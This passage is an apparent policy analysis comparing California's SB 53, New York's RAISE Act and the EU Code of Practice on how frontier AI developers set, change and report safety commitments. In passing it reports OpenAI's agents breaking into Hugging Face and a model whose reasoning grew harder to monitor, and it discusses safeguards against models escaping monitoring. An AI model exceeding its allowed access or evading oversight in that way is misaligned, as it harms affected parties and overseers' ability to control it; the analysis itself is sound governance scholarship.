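The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, in the column that describes risks, next to the column that lists required safeguards. OpenAI first describes the risk that attackers will use the model to carry out more cyberattacks, then the risk that a model with long-range autonomy will get past the technical barriers and monitoring that OpenAI uses to constrain it. On OpenAI's reading, safeguards against misuse address the first risk and safeguards against misalignment address the second, which doesn't arise if the model lacks that autonomy.

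That reading makes sense of the table, but the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. Another part of the framework also counts against it, because OpenAI includes a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously among the arguments staff can use to show that they have dealt with the risk of misalignment. This suggests that staff should establish a lack of autonomy as part of the safeguards case, whereas OpenAI treated it as a reason for not needing the safeguards. The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI may have done much of the required work under another name when it tested the model for autonomy.

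The evidence about autonomy was also thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on tests that it thought came close. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was also more cautious about uncertainty in cybersecurity than in autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it went without the safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy.

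Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project argues that the case is part of a wider pattern in which companies fail to keep commitments that conflict with a release. The group campaigns on this issue and is a party to the dispute, so its account needs checking against each company's documents.

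SB 53 has no rule about who interprets an unclear framework. A court might borrow the contract-law principle that an ambiguous term counts against the party that drafted it. But courts are wary of imposing penalties for breaking an unclear rule. If they applied that caution here, a company could lower its legal risk by writing an unclear framework. Johnston's group argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before it released the model, which would have taken the company little effort.

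The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some experts asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). By then OpenAI had named the Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, which has no clause on those protections. Anyone complaining to the Attorney General would have had to argue that the Preparedness Framework was also binding, or rely on OpenAI's general promise of "appropriate safety mitigations".

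### Changing the promise

Under SB 53, a large developer can weaken the promises in its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification.

The statute does not settle which version of a framework applies between the day a company changes it and the day it publishes the change, which can be up to 30 days later. Suppose a company drops its promise of two outside test teams on 1 March, releases a model without them on 2 March, and publishes the change on 30 March. If the old version still applied on 2 March, the release was a violation. If the new one already applied, the public learned about the change only after the company had acted on it.

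The Code subjects revisions to more scrutiny. A signatory must give the AI Office its updated framework, which must remain state of the art, so the AI Office can question whether a weaker version still meets the company's commitments. OpenAI has written one procedure for both regimes. Its legal department oversees changes to the Governance Framework. Material changes go to a board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and the company publishes them with reasons within 30 days. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to produce a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code.

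#### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-known case of a company weakening a promise is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. GovAI also found that the policy now only recommends, for the whole industry, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights. It found that Anthropic no longer commits to a full written case that it has reduced the risks from models able to automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic kept all the protections it already had.

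The old pledge was less firm than many people believed. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

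GovAI's researchers at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge, but later viewed it more favourably. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have either fallen behind its rivals or used the exception. Using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They thought it was better to drop the pledge openly. They also thought the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. But a pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious, and they doubted that a written report of unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

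SB 53's rule on revisions did not clearly apply to these changes, because Anthropic had already named a different document as its framework under the law. Anthropic's own rule, in version 3.0, is stricter about timing. It requires the company to publish the new text, with a record of the differences, on or before the day a change takes effect. The board must also approve the change. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly". It later dropped its own best-known commitment publicly and gave its reasons.

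In version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, so not every later revision weakened the policy. By July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4.

#### OpenAI's exception and its planned rewrite

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still lets the company lower its own requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a model with that capability at a High or Critical level and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

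If the Preparedness Framework were binding, a company that met these conditions could lower its safeguards without breaching it, because the framework includes the exception. Lowering them without telling anyone would be a breach. The Governance Framework has no such exception, so its text is stricter. OpenAI might still reach a similar result by deciding that the remaining risk was acceptable given that a more dangerous product was already on sale.

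OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face incident. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, and the incident gives the company good reason to do that. But if the Governance Framework is OpenAI's only framework under SB 53, the company can tighten or loosen the Preparedness Framework without having to give California a justification, unless it also materially changes the Governance Framework.

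### Do penalties lead companies to promise less?

Critics of laws like SB 53 can build a simple argument from these cases:

1. The law penalises a developer for breaking its framework.
2. The developer writes the framework and chooses how much to promise in it.
3. A precise or demanding promise is easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than a vague or modest one.
4. A developer that wants to avoid penalties will therefore promise less.

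The statute clearly supports the claim about penalties, and it leaves companies most of the choice about what to put in their frameworks. The example of the outside test teams supports the claim about precision. The Attorney General can show that a company used one team instead of two by counting them, but would need experts to show that its testing was not "suitable", and the company would bring its own experts to dispute this.

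A company may still have reasons to make precise promises, even if it can be penalized for breaking them. Precise promises help its staff make consistent decisions and may reassure customers and governments. The penalties are also small. If $1 million is too little to make a rich company delay a release, it is probably also too little to make the company remove useful detail from its framework. But a lawsuit would also bring legal fees, take up managers' time and expose embarrassing documents. Company lawyers are likely to worry about those effects whatever the maximum penalty.

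The law's ten required subjects prevent a developer from publishing an empty framework. They seem to have had some effect, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents both cover risks that their voluntary policies leave out. But a developer can cover a subject without promising much about it. OpenAI, for example, added loss of control to its Governance Framework but describes its capability levels for most of that category as exploratory and says they may change substantially.

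The EU Code's requirement that a framework be state of the art goes further, because it compares a company's promises with what is possible in the field. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it incorporates standards and industry-consensus best practices, which weaken if the whole industry relaxes. But OpenAI may have brought the European standard into California by using one document for both regimes. It commits in the Governance Framework to keeping that document state of the art, so California's Attorney General could in principle try to enforce the commitment, though it would be difficult to prove what the state of the art was on a given day.

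Reputation also limits how far a company can retreat. Some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the February rewrite, and the company offered new risk reports and a public list of safety goals alongside the change. GovAI warned that other developers might copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Public pressure works best on promises that people know about, such as Anthropic's famous pause pledge. Few people outside the field would notice if a company removed one sentence from a compliance document.

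The companies' documents give mixed support to the argument. The strongest evidence for it is that OpenAI kept its precise rules, including the halt at Critical and the safeguards for large-scale internal use, in its voluntary policy and left them out of the document it named under SB 53. We would expect this from a company avoiding legal risk. But a document written to satisfy two legal systems might be general for other reasons, and OpenAI has not said that it left the rules out to avoid penalties.

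Anthropic's pause pledge is weaker evidence than it first appears. The company dropped the pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the pledge was part of a policy that Anthropic had already declared voluntary, and the company blamed competition for the change. Anthropic may have separated the documents because it expected to relax the policy, but the different legal definitions of catastrophic risk would explain the separation equally well. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

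Vague frameworks also existed before the penalties did. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 had already hedged their promises, and a law that was not yet in force cannot have caused that. OpenAI has also kept the precise clauses in its voluntary policy since the law took effect, though it might have deleted them if it feared that the Attorney General would enforce them.

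The evidence better supports a narrower version of the argument. Companies still make precise promises, but OpenAI, at least, has kept some of its most important ones out of the document it names as binding. The Attorney General therefore probably cannot enforce those promises, though journalists and watchdogs can still hold the company to them.

California could narrow this gap by requiring more detail in frameworks. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make. If each framework had to name the safeguards required at each capability threshold, OpenAI would have to move the contents of its Preparedness Framework into the binding document or write something equivalent. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic proposed a larger change: third parties would judge whether each developer's case for the safety of its models is adequate, so companies would no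 longer write the standard that applies to them. For now, OpenAI's main binding promise about release is that it will not deploy a model whose risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI itself judges whether a model does.

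## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

No developer can make a frontier model perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Lawmakers have given that decision to different people. In 2025 New York's legislature voted to ban releases that posed an "unreasonable" risk, which would have left the final decision to a court. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company sets its own limit and commits to respecting it. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish how it decides, but doesn't require it to set a limit beyond which it won't release a model. If a company does publish a firm limit, SB 53 binds the company to it.

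### New York's ban and its removal

The RAISE Act originally set its own standard for release. The version that both houses passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required them to put appropriate safeguards against that risk in place before deployment. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited releases under nearly the same test.

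Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. An attack on a power grid by hackers who asked a model for advice at every step apparently fell outside the definition, however much damage it did.

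The bill did not define "unreasonable". American courts know the word from negligence law, where they often weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $5 million and would prevent an attack that does $1 billion in damage. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million, and the developer should have waited. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is only $1 million, and the release was reasonable. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two honest experts could give a court opposite answers.

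Under the ban, the Attorney General could have sued a developer over the risk itself, before anyone suffered harm. The Attorney General could have asked for a court order against the developer and a penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a repeat violation.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes such changes, which New York calls "chapter amendments", as a way for the governor to sign a bill she would otherwise veto. Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole text. Hochul signed it on 27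 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None in the statute |
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's own framework requires |
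| Large developer | Has spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Deployment | Includes the developer's own use, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance | Covers only making a model available to others, and not mainly for development or evaluation |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
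| Remedies | Penalties up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |

City & State reported that, instead of the ban, developers would have to include a warning in their safety plans, but the amended text contains no separate duty to warn. The closest provision requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model.

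Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield). She did not single out the ban. Technology companies had lobbied hard against the original bill, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change because companies would face similar rules in New York and California. The ban probably disappeared mainly because the governor started from California's text, which has no such rule. Her complaint does fit "unreasonable risk", since a developer can learn little from that phrase in advance. But the amended law is specific only about what a developer must publish, and is no more specific than the original bill about how much risk the developer may take.

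The bill's sponsors did recover some of what they had lost. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, whereas a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two requirements as identical. The difference could matter in court, though, because a company that promises to respond to a dangerous test result "as appropriate" has arguably described an approach without saying in detail what it will do. New York's Attorney General could then seek a penalty against the company for publishing a noncompliant framework.

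The amended Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The office could ask developers to explain their release decisions more fully. If it tried to set a maximum level of risk, a developer would have a good argument that the legislature had removed that kind of limit. The Act still forbids a large developer from deploying a model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not risk.

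### How the Code makes a company set its own limit

According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The article does not specify how much risk may remain afterwards. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets the company decide how much is acceptable, but prescribes the procedure for deciding. A signatory must complete the full procedure at least once before placing a model on the market.

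The company first identifies the systemic risks that the model poses. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It must also search systematically for other risks and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

It then analyses each risk. It gathers information from outside the model, such as incident records and forecasts, and runs "at least state-of-the-art" tests of what the model can do. It uses both to model how the harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

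The company judges the results against acceptance criteria, which it must describe and justify in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these include risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the company defines by what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and the model must not yet have reached the highest one. The framework must outline the safeguards required at each tier, and the company must approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A signatory should therefore know roughly which safeguards a model at a given tier needs before releasing it. OpenAI's voluntary framework did not indicate in advance which safeguards Astra would need.

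Risk tiers written in advance make it harder for a company to adjust its risk tolerance when a release is near. CSET argues that they prevent such adjustments, but a signatory can still revise its framework.

When the company applies its criteria, it must add a safety margin to allow for a model that improves after the tests, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose a tier starts at 60 solved tasks out of 100, and earlier tests have understated models' ability by about 10 tasks. A careful company would act as if the tier started at 50, or lower if it also doubted its safeguards. The Code gives no figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

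Finally, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it has determined that they are. If they aren't, or if the company foresees that they soon won't be, it must first reduce them. It may have to add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and it must then repeat the assessment. In its Model Report, it must justify the decision in detail and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

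#### What the AI Office can object to

The AI Office could object to a mistake at any of these steps, in most cases by citing the duty in Article 55(1) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It would naturally cite that duty if a company's tiers were not measurable, if its margin ignored a known weakness in its tests, or if it released a model after finding the risk unacceptable. If the tests fell short of the state of the art, the AI Office could also cite the duty to evaluate models. Weak protection of a model's weights would fall under the security duty.

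A company might answer that it had followed the Code. CSET writes that signatories have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. But according to the Code's opening objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore argue that a company had completed every step and still failed to mitigate a risk.

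The AI Office would have more trouble objecting only that a company's limit was too generous. The Code asks each company to show that its criteria ensure acceptable risk, but the same criteria define which risks the company accepts, so the requirement is circular unless "acceptable" has an independent meaning. However, the Code also requires tiers to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The recitals add that signatories should read every measure in light of that purpose, and they invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The AI Office could use these passages to argue that some limits are too lax for any company to adopt, but a court might still hesitate to replace a company's reasoned limit with one that is not in the Act.

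### An ambiguous test result

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by all these laws wants to release a model that may have crossed its threshold for cyberattacks, which is 60 solved tasks out of 100. The model solves 45, fails 35 and refuses to attempt the other 20. Its score is 45, well below the threshold, if refusals count as failures, but 65, above the threshold, if they count as successes because the model might have solved those tasks if it had tried. The developer has built a monitor that blocks dangerous requests, but has tried it for only two weeks.

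Under the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, the developer would have had to look beyond both scores and ask whether the model, acting largely by itself, might cause harm on the scale of 100 casualties or $1 billion. It would also have had to ask whether releasing the model now was reasonable given that risk. The Attorney General could have argued that a few more weeks of trials would do little harm compared with a major attack, and that the developer could have tested a version of the model that rarely refuses. The developer might have answered that it was selling the model only to vetted security firms, which lowered the risk. It would have had to decide before release, without knowing whether a court would agree.

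A signatory of the Code has to apply its own criteria. Because the model refused 20 tasks, the tests may not have measured its full ability, and the safety margin must allow for this. Unless the company can explain why the model could not have solved at least 15 of those tasks, it should treat the threshold as crossed and apply the safeguards that its framework lists for that tier. The Code sets no minimum trial period for the monitor, but it requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". If two weeks of trials cannot show this, the company cannot go ahead with a general release. It could still give a few vetted users access, because the Code lists staged access as an example of a safeguard, but it would first have to determine that the risk of this smaller release was acceptable.

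In California, whether the developer can release the model now depends on the framework it has published. If the framework counts refusals as successes and promises four weeks of trials for any new safeguard, the developer must wait another two weeks. If the framework says that senior staff will review the results and safeguards before each release, the developer can hold the review and release the model the same day. It must publish a summary of its assessment and may not mislead readers about the result, so reporting a score of 45 without mentioning the refusals could break the law. But SB 53 does not forbid the release once the developer has described the doubt honestly. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but no operative section of the Act requires due care before a release.

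The answer would be nearly the same under New York's amended law from January 2027. The main difference is that the law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles such cases, and one that offers nothing more definite than a review by senior staff might not meet that requirement.

The Code therefore constrains this release more reliably than California's law, even though the company sets the limit under both. A signatory must have measurable tiers for cyberattacks, must allow for the refusals, and must hold the model back if it cannot call the risk acceptable. New York's original ban might have been stricter or more lenient than the Code, depending on the judge. The ban also covered less, because it did not count human-directed cyberattacks as critical harm. Signatories of the Code must always assess the risk of cyberattacks.

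### Enforcing a company's own definitions

People disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (November 2026), Martino Lena points out that the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026, but has little power over the definitions it must use. Providers decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Because each provider decides differently, the AI Office cannot easily compare them.

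Martino Lena takes two of her examples from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success. This was the cautious choice, because it risks overstating what the model can do, while counting refusals as failures risks missing a dangerous ability. Martino Lena calls the choice defensible but objects that the card presents it as part of the method, when OpenAI had in effect decided which error it would rather make. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and wrote that it would not accept any further loss of this kind. Better tests could measure how much monitoring had weakened, but OpenAI would still have to decide how much weakening to accept.

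Her objection is partly right about the Code, because the circular definition of acceptable risk leaves the AI Office working largely with each company's own standard. But she understates what signatories have to reveal. A signatory must explain in its Model Report how it scored its tests, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards. The AI Office would therefore learn how a company had counted refusals. The Code does not specifically require the company to explain why it chose that method or to treat the choice as a judgement about risk. The full report goes to the AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

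Defenders of company-set limits reply that regulators do not yet know enough to set better ones. Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the Code, argues roughly this in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks regulators' thresholds would be more consistent but are still hard to define while AI risk management is so new. In the long run, he wants explicit limits like those in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

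The comparison with aviation helps explain the delay. Engineers can test a part until it breaks, combine the failure rates of many parts, and check the result against millions of hours of flight. An AI developer has no such record for catastrophic misuse, and people trying to misuse a model will change their methods once they learn how a safeguard works. If a regulator wrote "less than one chance in a million per year" into law today, a company could produce a calculation that met the figure, and the regulator would have little basis for disputing it. Martino Lena also concedes that fixed standards may be the wrong goal while the technology is changing so fast.

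The Code's standard should also rise without anyone setting a number. Frameworks, tests and risk estimates must all be at least state of the art, so if one company finds a better way to draw out a model's hacking ability, other signatories should eventually have to match it. Scoring by Stelling and colleagues suggests that when the Code came out, most companies could have done far better just by copying their peers' best practices.

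This argument works better for methods than for risk limits. Two companies could run equally good tests, agree that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a major attack, and still disagree about whether to release it. The state-of-the-art clause might help the AI Office challenge a company whose tiers were much laxer than everyone else's, since the tiers are part of the framework, but it would help little if most companies accepted the same high risk. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers accept as best, so the regulator's standard comes partly from the companies it supervises.

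Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Each provider would have to record what it decided at each point and on what principles. The AI Office could then see which companies differed from the rest and question their reasons, without needing to know the right answer first. This would make the choices in our example visible, and a company that counted refusals as failures would have to defend that against OpenAI's more cautious practice. A company could still openly choose a lax limit.

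The AI Office could also settle some measurement questions itself, such as how companies should count refusals or how long they should try out a new safeguard. Answering these takes far less knowledge than setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting recommended continuing guidance of this kind and regular revisions, perhaps every two years. They also warned that the AI Office had too few people to follow frontier developments, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

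## Documents a developer must file or publish at release

Regulators need to know how a company assessed a frontier model's risks before they can question its judgement. At release, most of that information is in three documents. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office a confidential Model Report, and California's SB 53 requires a public transparency report. Companies also publish system cards, which began as a voluntary practice. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to wait for an official response to any of these documents before releasing a model.

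### What each document contains

The Model Report under the European Commission's Code is the most detailed of these documents. In it, the developer describes the model's design, training and expected uses, and includes the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model). The developer also justifies the release, explains how it made the decision, and lists the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

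The developer must report every test result relevant to systemic risk and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can use these samples to judge whether the developer scored the model's outputs fairly. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also attach any available reports by outside testers, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why it used no outside testers.

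California requires much less. Under the statute, which AGORA reproduces, every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The statute does not require developers to explain why they thought the remaining risk was worth taking.

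A system card has no fixed contents. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in one, so the law can require part of a card that is otherwise voluntary.

| | Model Report | California transparency report | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Public | Public |
| Contents | Full test results with samples, safeguards, reasons for release, plans for six months | Basic facts; for large developers, four summaries on catastrophic risk | The company's choice, usually tests, risks and safeguards |
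| Deadline | When the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with permission | Before or at deployment | None of its own; California's if it contains the transparency report |
| Redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or legal duties | The company's choice, except in the part that California requires |
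| False statement | No penalty in the Code; possible breach of the AI Act, with fines | Up to $1 million per violation for a large developer, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | California's rule for statements about catastrophic risk; consumer law for others |

A developer that redacts its California report must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Code requires a public summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the full Model Report contains a false statement, outsiders may therefore never see it, and only the AI Office could catch it.

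Until enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories of the Code that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that has not signed the Code does not have to file a Model Report, but the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* instead list a report on how it intends to comply with the Act by other means.

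### The deadlines

The first EU filing is the notice to the Commission, which comes long before release. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to send it "without delay", and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. The Commission wants the notice to give the estimated training compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

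The Code also requires the company to approve its framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The company must then give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of approving it.

The developer must submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how the developer decided to proceed. It must also describe any changes that affect systemic risk more widely, such as a new training technique. The developer can leave the test results, samples and description of safeguards for the full report.

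California has a simpler rule. The developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model.

Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report within a reasonable time if it has reason to think that an incident, a new ability or something else has materially undermined its argument about the model's risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a new risk assessment and the update before releasing the change. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days, though the 15-day extension is available here too. For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

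A developer might give an existing model a tool for controlling other computers. The Code lists access to additional tools as one of the grounds for an update, but in California the developer could argue that the model itself is unchanged and needs no new report.

### A calendar for a staged release

In this example, the hypothetical American developer introduced earlier has signed the Code. It trains a model with 3.0 × 10^26 operations and releases it in stages. It finishes its compute estimate on 23 October 2026, notifies the Commission on 6 November, the last permitted day, and starts training that same day. It must approve its framework by 4 December and give the AI Office access to it by 11 December at the latest. Training ends on 1 February 2027, 87 days after it began.

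The first partners, one of them in Germany, build the model into products they sell, so this stage counts as placing the model on the market under EU law and deploying it under California law. The developer sends California summaries of the risks from internal use at the end of each quarter.

| Date in 2027 | Event | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Training ends | Notice and framework already filed | Framework already published |
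| 15 February | Extensive internal use begins | No separate filing | Any assessment of the risk goes into the next confidential summary |
| 1 March | Partners get access | Model Report or interim report; public summary of training data; documentation for the partners | Transparency report |
| 15 March | API opens to everyone | Update if wider access undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | No new report if the model is unchanged |
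| 22 March | | Last day for the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts the delay | |
| 31 March | Quarter ends | | Summary of internal-use assessments; last day to publish a framework change made on 1 March |
| 14 April | Developer publishes the weights | New decision on risk first; probably an updated Model Report | Apparently no new report if the model is unchanged |

With the extension, the developer can open its API to the whole Union on 15 March, but the AI Office may not see the full test results until 22 March. Until the results arrive, officials would have the company's reasons for release but could not check them against the evidence.

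Publishing the weights would probably require an update, because the developer will have argued that the risk was acceptable based on its own filters and monitoring, which do not work on copies that other people run. The developer could avoid a second report by covering the release of the weights in the first, but it would then have to justify that release on 1 March, six weeks before it planned to publish them.

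An incident at any point would require additional filings. The Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

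### Which filings can delay a launch

Most of these filings cannot delay a launch for long, because the developer only has to send or post them. The developer can proceed without waiting for the Commission to answer the notice. The quarterly summaries to California are due on a separate schedule. California's transparency report must be ready on 1 March, but a company that has done its tests can publish it at the same time as the model.

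The work behind the Model Report can take longer than writing it. Even with an extension for the paperwork, signatories must complete the full risk assessment before launch. If a safeguard fails its tests in late February, the developer has to fix it or narrow the release, even if the report is otherwise finished. An American company must also appoint a representative in the EU before its first launch there, and it must have approved its framework at least two weeks before the launch. It can plan both steps months in advance.

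Under these filing rules, an official's opinion can affect the release date only if a company needs the extension that lets it finish its report after launch. If the AI Office doubts the company's good faith, the company has to finish the whole report before launch.

### A system card checked against SB 53

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card. The card's executive summary covers all four subjects that SB 53 requires large developers to summarise.

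Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could help with making known chemical or biological weapons but falls short of the threshold for novel ones. It also reports that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The summary mentions external testing that agreed with the finding on AI research. It also describes biological safeguards identical to those for two earlier models, and a wider safety margin against attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help.

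The clearest sign of SB 53's influence in the summary is a reference to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic says it tested the model's risks "as outlined in" both that framework and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary presents the two sets of tests together, so a reader cannot tell which tests Anthropic would have skipped without the law.

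Most of this was probably established practice. A press release from the California State Senate described SB 53 as codifying developers' existing voluntary commitments. The main legal change is that Anthropic can no longer leave out the four summaries or publish them a month after launch. Much of the card still goes beyond what the law requires, including results on child safety, mental health and elections. Some of these results are unflattering, such as the finding that, in long conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on requests about surveillance and influence operations.

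The summary omits details a sceptical reader would want. It doesn't name the outside testers or describe their access, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, names METR in its summary. It also doesn't specify what test result would have put the model over the threshold for novel weapons, or the size of the wider safety margin. For misalignment, it relies on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before Opus 5.5 came out.

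SB 53 seems to permit most of this, since it does not specify how precise the summaries must be. The Code would require Anthropic to tell the AI Office what access it gave outside testers and why it chose them.

### Whether disclosure changes release decisions

SB 53 relies on transparency to make releases safer. For that to work, someone has to read the documents and be able to put pressure on the company.

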